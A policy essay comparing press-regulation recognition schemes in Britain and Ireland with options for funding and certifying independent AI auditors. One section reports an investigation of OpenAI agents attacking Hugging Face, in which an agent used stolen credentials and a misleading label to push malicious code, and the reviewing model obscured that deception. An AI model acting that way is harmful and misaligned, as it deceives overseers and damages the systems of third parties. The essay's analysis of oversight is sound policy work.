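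The Illinois audit law leaves room for an industry-built body, because the "generally accepted auditing standards" it refers to do not yet exist for frontier AI. If an industry forum wrote the first full set, a court might well adopt it. Such standards could be useful because developers know a great deal about testing their own models, but developers could also block any test they expected to fail.

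Evaluators chosen by developers could form the second part of a rival body. An evaluator that agrees its terms privately with the developer, as METR did with OpenAI, may do excellent work but depends on the developer's consent. Developers could go further by agreeing on a list of evaluators they found acceptable and giving it an official-sounding name. A developer could then meet the duty in Illinois, or the one OpenAI has proposed for federal law, by hiring from the list, provided the evaluator met the general tests of competence and independence.

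Standards that an AI developer sets for itself resemble the *Guardian*'s arrangement. California and Illinois require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but each developer decides how much to commit to in its framework.

Legislators can make a rival industry body less attractive by specifying the credential they want. If a law gives a benefit to any developer with an "independent" auditor or "recognised" standards, an industry body can claim to meet the description, as newspapers can under the Online Safety Act. It could not make that claim if the law required an auditor approved by a state-recognised certifier.

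A certifier takes time to set up, and developers will need auditors in the meantime. IPSO signed up most of the press during a similar delay. A law could let developers use uncertified auditors only until a fixed date, so that the temporary arrangement does not become permanent.

### Telling a rival from a real alternative

A body set up by the industry can still be legitimate. Leveson wanted publishers to organise their own regulator. A government deciding whether to trust such a body could ask these questions.

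| Question | IPSO | What to look for in an AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the standards? | Publishers can block changes to the code | Whether developers can veto a test or a pass mark |
| Does it act on its own initiative? | It can open standards investigations but never has | Whether it has examined a developer that did not invite it |
| Has it penalised a leading member? | It has upheld complaints against national papers but never fined one | Whether a finding has ever delayed a release or forced a costly change |
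| Can outsiders check its record? | Partly; it does not record breaches that publishers handle themselves | Whether it reports failed audits and audits that a developer cut short |
| Who reviews it? | Reviewers it appoints | Whether an outsider has tested it against criteria it did not write |
| What does a member lose by leaving? | Little, since a publisher can use its own code and complaints system | Whether a developer that leaves loses a contract, a licence or a legal benefit |

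A new body will do badly on some of these questions simply because it has had no time to build a record. The answers become more informative after a few years, and especially after a serious incident. A government should also watch what the body does once the threat of legislation fades. If it then narrows its rules or explains fewer of its decisions, its earlier conduct was probably a response to the threat.

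Outside review is the most useful test for a young body because it does not depend on a long record. IPSO's supporters would argue that they object to the state's recogniser on principle, so their refusal does not prove that IPSO would fail. A government could meet this objection by separating assessment from recognition. It could invite an industry body to choose an assessor from a list of independent experts. The assessor would test the body against the published criteria and report in public. A body that passed would gain credibility without accepting a recogniser's authority. If a body refused this assessment too, its objection to the state would not explain the refusal.

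## Paying auditors and certifiers without letting the payer control them

Critics of each British press body have attacked its source of funding. Publishers fund IPSO, a charitable trust funds Impress, and the Treasury paid to set up the Press Recognition Panel. The companies best able to pay AI auditors are the ones they would audit. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors told the truth far more often once factories could no longer choose or pay them. The result supports paying AI auditors from a shared pool, although frontier AI has far fewer companies than India has factories.

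### The money behind the press bodies

Under the Charter, the Treasury had to fund the Press Recognition Panel for its first three years, after which the panel could charge fees to the regulators it recognised. The government funding gave opponents who already called the scheme state regulation another argument. But it does not seem to have made the panel deferential, since the panel has repeatedly criticised successive governments for abandoning the system. The panel's *Annual report and financial statements for the period ended 31 March 2015* lists its external auditor as the Comptroller and Auditor General, who reports to Parliament rather than to ministers.

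A less obvious danger of fees is that a panel that depended on them would lose its income if it withdrew recognition from Impress, the only regulator it could charge. A recogniser with a single applicant is safer with a government grant, provided ministers cannot threaten the grant every year. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies regulators, describes the budget decision as a "pinch-point" for undue influence. It found that 90% of the economic regulators it surveyed receive their budgets one year at a time. An AI recogniser's grant should last longer, perhaps five years.

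Impress's funding has caused it more trouble. The High Court rejected the publishers' complaints about money from Max Mosley's family trust, but publishers who wanted a reason to stay out could still say that one of their best-known opponents was paying for the regulator. Mosley had won a privacy case against the *News of the World* in 2008.

The money reached Impress through a separate charity, the Independent Press Regulation Trust. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the trust puts its annual income between £1.00 million and £1.34 million from 2021 to 2025. According to accounts reproduced in *The Independent Press Regulation Trust*, a page on a charity data site, the trust gave away £1.25 million in the year to April 2023. The trustees reported that they relied solely on donations, but did not name the donors.

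An intermediary puts some distance between donor and regulator, but this one offers little financial security. In April 2025 it had net assets of about £93,000, roughly one month's spending. Impress has a budget to March 2029, and the Press Recognition Panel accepted in its 2025 review that the funding was adequate. The Charter's funding criterion covers the size and length of a settlement but not the number of donors, so a regulator can meet it while depending on a single donor.

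Impress could hardly have raised this money from its members. A bill of £1 million a year, split among the 22 publishers it regulated at the time of the court case, would have come to about £45,000 each, far more than most small news sites could afford.

IPSO has enough members who can pay, but they are the companies it regulates. The publishers' Regulatory Funding Company collects the money. IPSO's *Annual Report 2024* describes a new five-year funding settlement with the publishers. This meets the Charter's standard for length for a recognised regulator and makes yearly threats to the budget less likely. But IPSO will have to negotiate the next settlement with the same companies. Depending on them for money may help explain why IPSO has never used its strongest powers, though its rules, which publishers also shaped, are an equally plausible reason.

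### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes METR's 2026 investigation of a serious incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR charged OpenAI no fee but still depended on the company for almost everything else. METR's policy is to refuse payment for such work but accept free computing credits, as it did from OpenAI.

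The credits probably gave OpenAI less influence than its control over the terms did. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and none covered the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its internal inquiry. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30.

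OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice after they raised questions about the records and pointed out gaps. The number of transcripts they had seen rose from about 285 to about 1,300. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. This was a good check on the records OpenAI had given them, but they could make it only because OpenAI had let them return.

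Wijk and colleagues also admit that METR's need for good relations with developers affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their findings. They knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. A rule about fees would not remove this pressure, because METR charged no fee. The pressure arises because a developer can refuse the next investigation, so a legal duty to admit auditors would do more to reduce it.

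The investigators' main tool was not independent of OpenAI either. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that read most of the records, was also running about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a label that made the change look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. The investigators caught this but thought they had probably missed other errors. TNW reported that Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

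Even if an independent fund had bought the credits, the investigators would still have been using a model from the company under investigation. A better safeguard would be to run a sample of the transcripts through another developer's model on secure computers and have people check wherever the two models' results differed.

### California's rules on fees and conflicts

California's SB 813 allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but no part of the payment may depend on the result. According to the text published by GovBuddy, an IVO should also not depend on that company operationally or for its management.

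These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but it can still hire a different auditor next time. As an invented example, suppose an auditor makes a profit of $600,000 a year from one developer, so a five-year renewal would be worth $3 million. If a critical report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, writing one would cost the auditor $1.2 million in expected profit (0.4 × $3 million). This arrangement would comply with the fee rule.

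AB 1405, as reproduced by CalMatters, has more detailed rules for registered auditors. An auditor may not accept work if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee does not count. It also cannot audit anything it designed or operated for the client, so a consultancy could not build a developer's safety controls and then audit them. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. The state accountancy board can already discipline accountants, but their profession's rules were not written with AI developers in mind.

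The two laws also fund the state's own work differently. AB 1405's registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. They go into a dedicated fund, but the agency can spend the money only if the legislature appropriates it, so legislators could still leave the register underfunded. SB 813 contains no fee for IVOs, so the agency must find another source of money to pay for designating them.

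SB 813 assumes that the market rate is enough to pay for a proper audit. In the Indian state of Gujarat it was not.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether those auditors would report more honestly if the factories no longer chose or paid them.

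The existing system had strict rules. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results.

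The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of the factories in a new system, which ran for two years and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
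- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these factories so that the researchers could compare the two groups.

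| Result | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better firms signing up. Some dishonesty remained, since auditors in the new system still reported far more readings just below the limit than the back-checks found.

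About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The fall came from the dirtiest factories and was mostly in water pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limit, so these factories risked the most from an honest report. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

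The evidence that the reform cut pollution is weaker than the evidence that it made auditors more honest. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect. Auditors in the new system reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy pay began, so it probably helped. Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefit at $7,300.

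The reform did not lead more factories to submit audits. About 70% of those in the new system submitted one each year, much the same as in the other group, even though the regulator could close those that did not. By the two tests taken from Leveson, the reform improved independence but not inclusiveness.

### Few auditors and few clients

The Gujarat experiment covered hundreds of factories and, in its first year, 42 audit firms. A country might have six large AI developers and five auditors able to assess them. A developer could get to know all five, and if an audit needed biologists and only two auditors had them, it could often guess which one it would get. Assignment would still remove the threat that matters most, because the developer could not dismiss an auditor for a critical report. Developers could, however, complain together about an auditor they all disliked, so the certifier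 should publish its reasons whenever it drops an auditor.

An AI auditor needs longer to learn a client's systems than a pollution inspector needs to sample waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need time to learn about a client. A three-year term with no immediate renewal would give an AI auditor time to understand the developer without an incentive to go easy on it to keep the contract.

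Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could repeat a test for dangerous abilities if the developer had kept the same version of the model and allowed access to it. This isn't guaranteed, as METR's investigators could not question the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. A second team is less useful for judging whether managers would really delay a profitable release, since two competent auditors could disagree in good faith. If their pay depended on agreeing, they would learn to guess each other's answers.

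Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative to back-checks, in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. This could suit AI audits well. A certifier could plant a false entry in a developer's safety records, or a hidden flaw in a copy of a model, and pay auditors partly for finding it. It would also have to cut their pay for false alarms, or they would report everything. Someone at the developer would need to know and could tip off the auditor, so the certifier should tell as few people as possible.

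Honest audits will also have less effect on developers if no official acts on them, whereas the dirtiest factories in Gujarat had a regulator to fear. No government could settle these doubts by repeating the Gujarat experiment on AI developers, because six developers are too few to give a reliable result.

### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Who could use the money to gain influence | Main advantage | Example |
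|---|---|---|---|
| The client | The developer, by threatening to hire someone else | Simple, and needs no new public body | SB 813 allows it |
| A levy pool | Whoever sets the budget and assigns the auditors | No developer can punish its own auditor | Gujarat's trial pool, though research funds paid for it |
| The state, by grant | Ministers or legislators, whenever the grant is due | Developers have no hold over the budget | The Press Recognition Panel's first years |
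| Philanthropists | The donors, by stopping their gifts | Can start before any law exists | Impress |

Having the audited company pay its auditor is the weakest way to fund compulsory audits. A state grant would keep developers from controlling the budget, but taxpayers would be paying to check the products of very rich companies, and a government that disliked audits could quietly cut the grant. Philanthropists could help by paying to train auditors or develop new tests, but they should not be a certifier's main funders, because it might have to close if one foundation changed its priorities.

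Britain already funds other watchdogs through levies. The law requires the audit profession to contribute to the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees the auditing of company accounts (FRC's *Funding*). AI has too few auditors to support a certifier this way, so developers would have to pay. A voluntary levy would let them decide whether the certifier survived. The levy for the body that oversees charity fundraising is voluntary, but the government has a reserve power to make it compulsory if the voluntary arrangements fail (Fundraising Regulator's *Annual report and accounts 2024/25*). The levy on frontier developers should be compulsory from the start, because there are so few of them that one refusal could leave a large gap in the budget.

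### The cost of a levy pool

Suppose a government sets up a pool for six large developers. All the figures are invented.

| Yearly cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Main audits, including computing | 6 × $4m | $24m |
| Repeat tests by a second team | 20% of $24m | $4.8m |
| Investigations of serious incidents | 2 × $1.5m | $3m |
| Running the certifier | | $4.2m |
| **Total running cost** | | **$36m** |
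| Building a six-month reserve over three years | $18m ÷ 3 | $6m |
| **Levy in each of the first three years** | | **$42m** |

The government could divide half of the levy equally and half in proportion to each developer's spending on AI. If *T* is the total levy, *n* the number of developers and *s* one developer's share of their combined spending, that developer pays:

*T* × (1/(2*n*) + *s*/2)

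A developer responsible for 40% of the six developers' combined AI spending would at first pay a levy of $11.9 million a year, and one responsible for 2% would pay $3.9 million. If the six spend $100 billion a year in total, the levy would be about 0.03% of the larger developer's AI spending and 0.2% of the smaller one's, so cost would be a poor reason for either to object.

Splitting half the levy equally makes the pool less dependent on its biggest payer. The largest developer provides 28% of the income, compared with 40% if the levy were based only on spending. Once the reserve is full, the total levy falls to $36 million and the largest developer's share to $10.2 million. If that developer then refused to pay, the reserve could cover the gap for about 21 months while the government took it to court.

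Developers should have no veto over the certifier's budget. The press criteria require a regulator to agree its funding with the industry, and an AI developer could use the same rule to underfund its certifier. The certifier could instead publish a five-year budget, invite objections and ask the recogniser to confirm that it is adequate. The recogniser would have its own grant, so it would gain nothing by approving a larger levy.

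A pool would give the certifier a great deal of power, because the certifier would approve, assign and pay the auditors, who might then hesitate to criticise it. Assigning audits by public lottery among suitably qualified auditors and publishing a scale of fees would make favouritism easier to spot.

### Staff who move between auditors and developers

Even with a pool, an auditor's employees may hope to work for a developer one day. They may not want to offend a possible employer, especially one that pays much better than a small non-profit.

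Legislators dropped AB 1405's 12-month ban on auditors joining a client, so an auditor can discuss a job with a developer immediately after finishing a report on it.

The law is stricter about people who move from a company to an audit firm. The firm may not assign someone to audit a former employer if, in the previous 12 months, that person had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. This suits small evaluators better than the blanket ban in the 2025 version, because a former employee can still examine parts of the company she had nothing to do with. If she still owns shares in it, the general rule on financial interests should keep her off the audit.

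A 12-month ban on joining a client would discourage some good people from becoming auditors. It would be less of a burden if it covered only the developer they had just audited, since in the example they could still join any of the other five. The pool could also compensate people who had to turn down a job. Paying four of them $200,000 each would cost $800,000 a year, about 2% of the pool's running costs.

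The certifier's senior staff would need a wider ban, covering every developer and auditor, because their decisions affect the whole market. Few experts would accept that without good pay, so a certifier with a small budget might have to choose between staff who know the technology and staff who have no plans to return to the industry.

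## Recognition schemes that firms did join

The *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Mirror* stay outside the recognised system in Britain, but their Irish editions belong to a press council that the Irish government has recognised. Britain also has recognition schemes for company auditors, who must take part, and for health practitioners in fields such as counselling, who choose to. Comparing these schemes with the British press scheme gives some idea of what put publishers off.

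### Ireland's Press Council

According to the Press Council of Ireland, an industry steering committee designed the scheme in contact with the Minister for Justice. The council opened in 2007. Its ombudsman decides complaints, and either side can appeal to the council's board.

Legal recognition came three years later. Section 44 of the Law Reform Commission's *Defamation Act 2009* lets the minister recognise a body that meets minimum requirements. Only one body can be recognised at a time, and no other may call itself the Press Council. Both houses of the Irish parliament approved the minister's order on 20 April 2010. The Press Council of Ireland quoted its chairman as saying that publishers could now take part "without fear of legal risk".

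Politicians therefore decide who gets recognition in Ireland, with no equivalent of the Press Recognition Panel. By the British publishers' argument, this should have been harder to accept than the Charter. But the Act's requirements, as the Law Reform Commission sets them out, are much less demanding for publishers than the British criteria.

| | Ireland | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants recognition | The Minister for Justice, with the approval of both houses | The Press Recognition Panel |
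| Regulator's board | Seven public-interest directors, five for publishers and one for journalists | Mostly people independent of the press, and no serving editors |
| Funding | Members' subscriptions only | A budget agreed between the industry and the board |
| Penalties | Corrections, retractions and published decisions, with no mention of fines | Must include a power to fine |
| Arbitration of legal claims | Not required | Required |

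The Irish funding rule bans gifts, so a regulator that relied on a charitable trust's money, as Impress does, could not be recognised there. The rule also makes the council depend entirely on the publishers it oversees for its funding. A committee made up largely of industry representatives sets the levy on each title. The ombudsman's office has three people, and the council's *Annual Report 2024* puts the year's costs at €372,821, less than a third of what the charity behind Impress gave away in the year to April 2023.

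The same report lists more than 100 member publications as of October 2025, including 16 national newspapers. Among these are the *Irish Times*, the *Irish Independent*, the *Irish Sun*, the *Irish Daily Mail*, the *Irish Daily Mirror* and the Irish edition of the *Sunday Times*. No large national title is missing. As a rough check on coverage, 210 complainants named a publication in 2024, and only 16 of them complained about one outside the council.

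### What Irish publishers gained by joining

The main legal benefit was a defence to libel claims called fair and reasonable publication. Section 26 of Ireland's *Defamation Act 2009* lists the matters a court could consider when deciding whether publishing a statement was fair. For a Press Council member, these included how far it had followed the council's code and obeyed its rulings. A publisher outside the council could get similar credit by showing that it had followed equivalent standards.

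This was a far weaker incentive than section 40, the British costs rule. Membership was one of ten factors, and publishers that did not join could match it. Michael Kealey, a media lawyer, reports in *The truth carriers* (2026) that no publisher ever won a High Court trial with the defence. The defence may still have helped publishers settle cases on better terms, but they had little reason to count on it.

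Press Council membership no longer counts towards the defence. Ireland's *Defamation (Amendment) Act 2026* replaced section 26 with a simpler test, in force since 1 March 2026, that does not mention the Council. A publisher must now show that it reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, that it acted in good faith, and that the subject was of public interest.

The same Act gives members a different advantage. Before suing over a newspaper article, a solicitor must tell the client about the council's complaints procedure and swear to the court that they have done so. The time limit for suing stops running while the council considers a complaint, so a claimant can use the free procedure without losing the right to go to court. The council hears complaints only about its members, so a publisher outside it has no such procedure to offer.

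Another part of the Act resembles a mild version of section 40. A judge could invite both sides to use the council's procedure and, when deciding who pays the legal costs, take account of an unreasonable refusal by either. Unlike section 40, this would not penalise a publisher simply for being outside the council. It also needs a minister to bring it into force, which had not happened by 8 May 2026 (Irish Statute Book, 2026).

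Members have other reasons to stay. According to the Press Council of Ireland's *Press Council Membership Criteria* (2026), the law protects the documents that members exchange in a complaint, and the council's published decisions, from libel claims. In 2024 Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, also offered grants for local reporting that it would pay only to Press Council members.

### Refusals and weak results in Ireland

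Those grants exposed a weakness in how the council chose its members. Tripe+Drisheen, a local news site in Cork, had provisionally won €38,000 and applied to join so it could collect the money. The council rejected its application in March 2025. The Irish Times' *Journalist brings High Court challenge after Press Council rejects local website's membership* (2025) reports that the site's founder, JJ O'Donoghue, sued because the council would not tell him which of its nine criteria he had failed. In October a judge gave him permission to proceed, according to The Irish Times' *High Court allows journalist to proceed with challenge to Press Council rejection* (2025).

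In January 2026 the council improved its procedure by inviting more publications to join and promising to give every applicant reasons for its decision (Press Council of Ireland, 2026). Applicants must have existed for a year and must satisfy the council that they have proper editorial oversight, which still leaves it a lot of discretion. Yet the 2009 Act entitles the owner of "any periodical" in circulation to membership, and the 2026 Act makes clear that this includes online-only publications. An industry-funded body that controls access to grants could use its discretion to keep out small competitors, although there is no evidence that the council did so.

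The news website Gript has tested the council's authority over a member that resists a ruling. The ombudsman upheld a complaint from Dublin City University about Gript's reporting on the university's training for sex education teachers, and the council rejected Gript's appeal in June 2025. The Irish Times' *High Court refuses Gript’s application for stay on publication* (2025) reports that Gript then asked a judge to suspend its duty to publish the decision, and lost. Its wider challenge to the ruling was still going on in May 2026, according to The Irish Times' *John McGuirk resigns from Gript amid deepening acrimony with website’s co-owner* (2026). Gript is not on the October 2025 list of members, which does not explain absences.

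The council's results are modest. It received 305 complaints in 2024, and complainants dropped 157 of them after a first enquiry. The ombudsman decided 25 and upheld three, and the council overturned two of those three on appeal. IPSO, which British campaigners call toothless, upheld 46% of the complaints it decided in 2025. The two bodies may receive very different complaints, so these figures do not prove that the Irish council is more lenient, but they provide no evidence that it is stricter.

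Nearly all publishers have joined Ireland's scheme, but it would probably not satisfy the people who wanted Leveson's reforms. Like the old Press Complaints Commission, the Press Council of Ireland does not rule on whether a newspaper broke the code if the newspaper and the complainant settle.

### Company auditors in Britain

British law requires most large companies to have their accounts audited every year. Under the Companies Act 2006, only a person or firm registered with a recognised supervisory body may sign these audits. Four accountancy bodies are recognised: the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, its Scottish and Irish counterparts, and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) oversees all four.

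This is the closest existing match to a scheme in which an independent body certifies AI auditors. The FRC acts as the recogniser, the accountancy bodies certify the audit firms, and the audit firms check the companies. But unlike a pure recogniser, the FRC also inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers itself, and can fine the firms that carried them out.

Every auditor who signs a statutory audit belongs to the scheme, because signing one without registration is an offence. The Leveson Inquiry refused to treat professional bodies such as the General Medical Council as models for the press because their power also comes from laws that restrict who may practise, even though people often call them self-regulatory. Accountants had formed professional bodies in the nineteenth century, so legislators could build on organisations that the profession already accepted.

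Full membership has not guaranteed good audits. In July 2020 the FRC reported that 29 of the 88 audits it had inspected at the seven largest firms, or 33%, needed more than limited improvements. By 2023 the share at the largest firms had fallen to 23%. The FRC deliberately inspects many of the riskier audits, so these figures overstate how common the problem is. A poor grade means that the auditor had not done enough work to support its opinion, not necessarily that the company's accounts were wrong.

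Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company, shows how badly an audit by a registered firm can fail. It collapsed in January 2018 with liabilities of almost £7 billion. KPMG, one of the four largest accountancy firms, had audited it for 19 years and approved its accounts the previous spring. In 2022 KPMG was fined £14.4 million because its staff gave FRC inspectors misleading information about their work on Carillion and another company. In 2023 the FRC fined KPMG £21 million for failures in its Carillion audits.

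The second fine is more troubling for anyone designing a certification scheme. The FRC had inspected one of the Carillion audits before the company failed, but inspectors who rely on an auditor's own files can miss poor work if the auditor alters or creates documents for them. The scheme let the FRC punish KPMG afterwards, but the FRC could hardly have barred the firm from auditing. The four largest firms audit nearly all of Britain's biggest companies, and the other three could not easily have taken on KPMG's clients.

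### Accredited health registers

British law restricts titles such as "registered nurse" and "physiotherapist" to people on official registers, but anyone can work as a counsellor or psychotherapist. Many who do belong to a professional association that keeps its own register, sets standards and hears complaints.

The Health and Social Care Act 2012 gave the Professional Standards Authority (PSA) the power to accredit these voluntary registers. The PSA also oversees the official regulators of health professionals. When accrediting a register, it checks how the register handles matters such as complaints, training standards and conflicts of interest, but it does not regulate the practitioners on it. In this role, the PSA is closer to the Press Recognition Panel than either the Irish minister or the FRC is.

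The first registers gained accreditation in 2013. By the early 2020s the PSA had accredited more than 20, with about 100,000 practitioners between them. Nobody knows what share of the field this represents, because practitioners outside the scheme do not have to register anywhere. The total also overstates the scheme's appeal to practitioners. When a large counselling association won accreditation, thousands of counsellors came under the scheme at once, although they had joined the association for other reasons.

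An accredited register can display the PSA's quality mark from the day it is approved, and some employers look for the mark when they hire. These benefits are small, but accreditation took little effort because most of the registers already existed and only needed to improve their rules. A practitioner who wants to avoid oversight can still choose not to join a register. Someone struck off an accredited register for misconduct can also keep working as a counsellor, because the register controls only its own membership.

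The PSA suspended the Society of Homeopaths' accreditation in 2021 after the society failed to meet conditions, some of them about members who offered a purported cure for autism. The society then left the scheme, and the PSA could not stop its members from practising. The Press Recognition Panel would be in the same position if it withdrew recognition from Impress. But the PSA still had many other registers to oversee, whereas the panel would have none.

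### Comparing the schemes on four variables

| Scheme | Is joining compulsory? | Was a benefit live from the first day? | Did the industry help design it? | Was a rival available? | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Press Council | No | No; it opened in 2007, and the legal benefits came with recognition in 2010 | Yes | No recognised rival, by law | All the large national titles |
| UK audit | Yes | Yes, the right to sign audits | Yes; the law built on existing bodies | No, only a choice among four recognised bodies | Everyone who signs statutory audits |
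| Accredited health registers | No | Yes, a quality mark | Partly; professions wrote their own registers' rules | Yes, unaccredited registers or none | About 100,000 practitioners, share unknown |
| UK press | No | Only a minor one, protection from exemplary damages | Publishers were consulted, but politicians settled the terms | Yes, IPSO | No large national title |

Ireland provides the strongest evidence because the same companies faced a similar choice in two countries. In Ireland they joined a regulator that a minister had recognised under an Act of Parliament, so their objection in Britain cannot have been to every form of state recognition. Their Irish editions are a small part of their business, which may be why they tolerated the law, but the *Irish Times* and the *Irish Independent*, for which Ireland is the main market, also joined.

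The size of the legal benefit does not explain the difference well. Irish publishers set up their council before it had any legal standing, and the defence they later gained was weak. They may have hoped for better libel laws or wanted to prevent state intervention. Ofcom research cited by the Leveson Inquiry found that most self-regulatory schemes began at least partly because an industry feared that the state would step in. Irish publishers also had more to fear from libel claims. Kealey notes that claimants in Ireland, unlike those in England, do not have to prove serious harm, which makes Ireland an attractive place to sue. Even a slight advantage in court may therefore have been worth a small subscription.

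The industry's part in the design fits the pattern better. Irish publishers wrote much of their own scheme, which the state then recognised. Auditors and counsellors likewise already belonged to the bodies that later gained recognition. In Britain, politicians published criteria and waited for a press regulator to meet them.

However, an industry that designs its own scheme will usually make it lenient. Ireland's scheme is more inclusive than Britain's but less independent of the industry. Irish publishers hold five of the 13 seats on the council's board, control the council's income and face no fines. If Britain had offered those terms, most of its national papers might well have joined, but the result would have resembled a state-recognised IPSO more than the regulator Leveson wanted.

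The effect of a rival body is harder to judge. IPSO made it easier for British publishers to stay out of the recognised system, but they created IPSO because they disliked that system. Irish publishers had no reason to create a rival because the recognised body was already theirs, so the Irish ban on a second recognised council may have made little difference.

Compulsion is the only one of the four variables that guarantees participation. But the audit scheme shows that even when a law obliges every auditor to register, somebody still has to find and punish poor work.

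Advertising regulation shows how to reach firms that refuse to cooperate without making them join anything. At the time of the Leveson Inquiry, the industry's own Advertising Standards Authority dealt with complaints about misleading advertisements, and official regulators normally acted only when it referred a case to them. An advertiser that ignored the authority could face a regulator with legal powers. The industry also had a reason to keep its authority credible, because the regulators could leave cases to it only if it handled them properly. The British press scheme has no regulator that can step in when a publisher refuses to cooperate.

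Four cases are too few to separate the effects of four variables. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be 16 combinations, and these schemes cover only four. The schemes also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as how severe the penalties were and how much firms stood to lose from closer scrutiny. Three of the four were included because people joined them, so the comparison probably omits schemes that offered an immediate benefit or involved the industry and still failed.

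Under a recent change to Irish libel law, membership of the council no longer helps with the defence. If the big publishers stay in anyway, that benefit was probably not what kept them there. This will be imperfect evidence, because the new duty on solicitors to tell clients about the council took effect on the same day.

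## What carries over from newspapers to AI developers

The failure of Britain's press scheme suggests an argument against any voluntary scheme for certifying AI auditors:

1. Publishers could lawfully stay outside the recognised system.
2. Staying outside cost them little.
3. They could punish politicians who tried to raise that cost.
4. These conditions made the scheme fail.
5. AI developers would be in much the same position.
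6. A voluntary scheme for AI auditors would therefore fail too.

The best objection to the claim that these conditions caused the failure comes from Ireland. Publishers there joined a scheme they had largely written themselves, even though refusing was just as easy as in Britain and Irish politicians presumably want good coverage as much as British ones do.

Voluntary membership, few consequences for refusing, and political power therefore allow an industry to turn down terms it dislikes, but they do not guarantee that a scheme will fail. On the corrected argument, a voluntary AI scheme would either lose important developers, and so fail the test of inclusiveness, or keep them by being lenient, and so fail the test of independence. The strength of this prediction depends on how closely developers resemble publishers.

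### How free developers are to refuse

Developers are already less free to refuse outside oversight than publishers were, because Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor from 2028. The auditor will not have to be certified.

Illinois is also an exception. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four California bills from 2025 that lost an audit requirement on their way through the legislature. One was SB 53, the frontier AI law, and the others dealt with AI in health care and companion chatbots.

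Some developers have accepted outside testing without being legally required to. CSIS reports that by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assess their models before release. Meta is not on the list. These agreements are the best evidence that a voluntary scheme can attract leading developers. But three of the five companies signed while the White House was considering government review of new models, so they may have hoped to avoid something stricter. Testing a model's abilities is also less demanding for a company than an audit of its management and security.

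The American government has leverage over AI developers that British ministers never had over newspapers. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. A company that may need the government's permission to sell its products has a reason to cooperate with it on other matters.

Publishers could also appeal to a long tradition of freedom from licensing, which England let lapse for the press in 1695. Many journalists see any official approval as a step back towards it. AI developers have no such history, and CSIS recalls that OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. But support for licensing in principle may not last once legislators draft the details. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint does not include licences for auditors.

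The small number of leading developers helps a scheme, because each refusal would be conspicuous and officials could deal with every company individually. But it also makes joint resistance easier, because half a dozen companies can agree on a common position much more readily than the 100 or so publishers in IPSO. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, had commented on the American and European rules it studied.

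### Why Leveson's reforms stalled

In *Public Inquiries and UK Press Regulation*, Street, Harker and Cross compare two explanations for why governments never carried out Leveson's plan in full. One is that public inquiries let governments put off a difficult decision until people lose interest. The other is that newspapers have too much power over politicians. They conclude that press power was at least as important as any weakness in the inquiry system.

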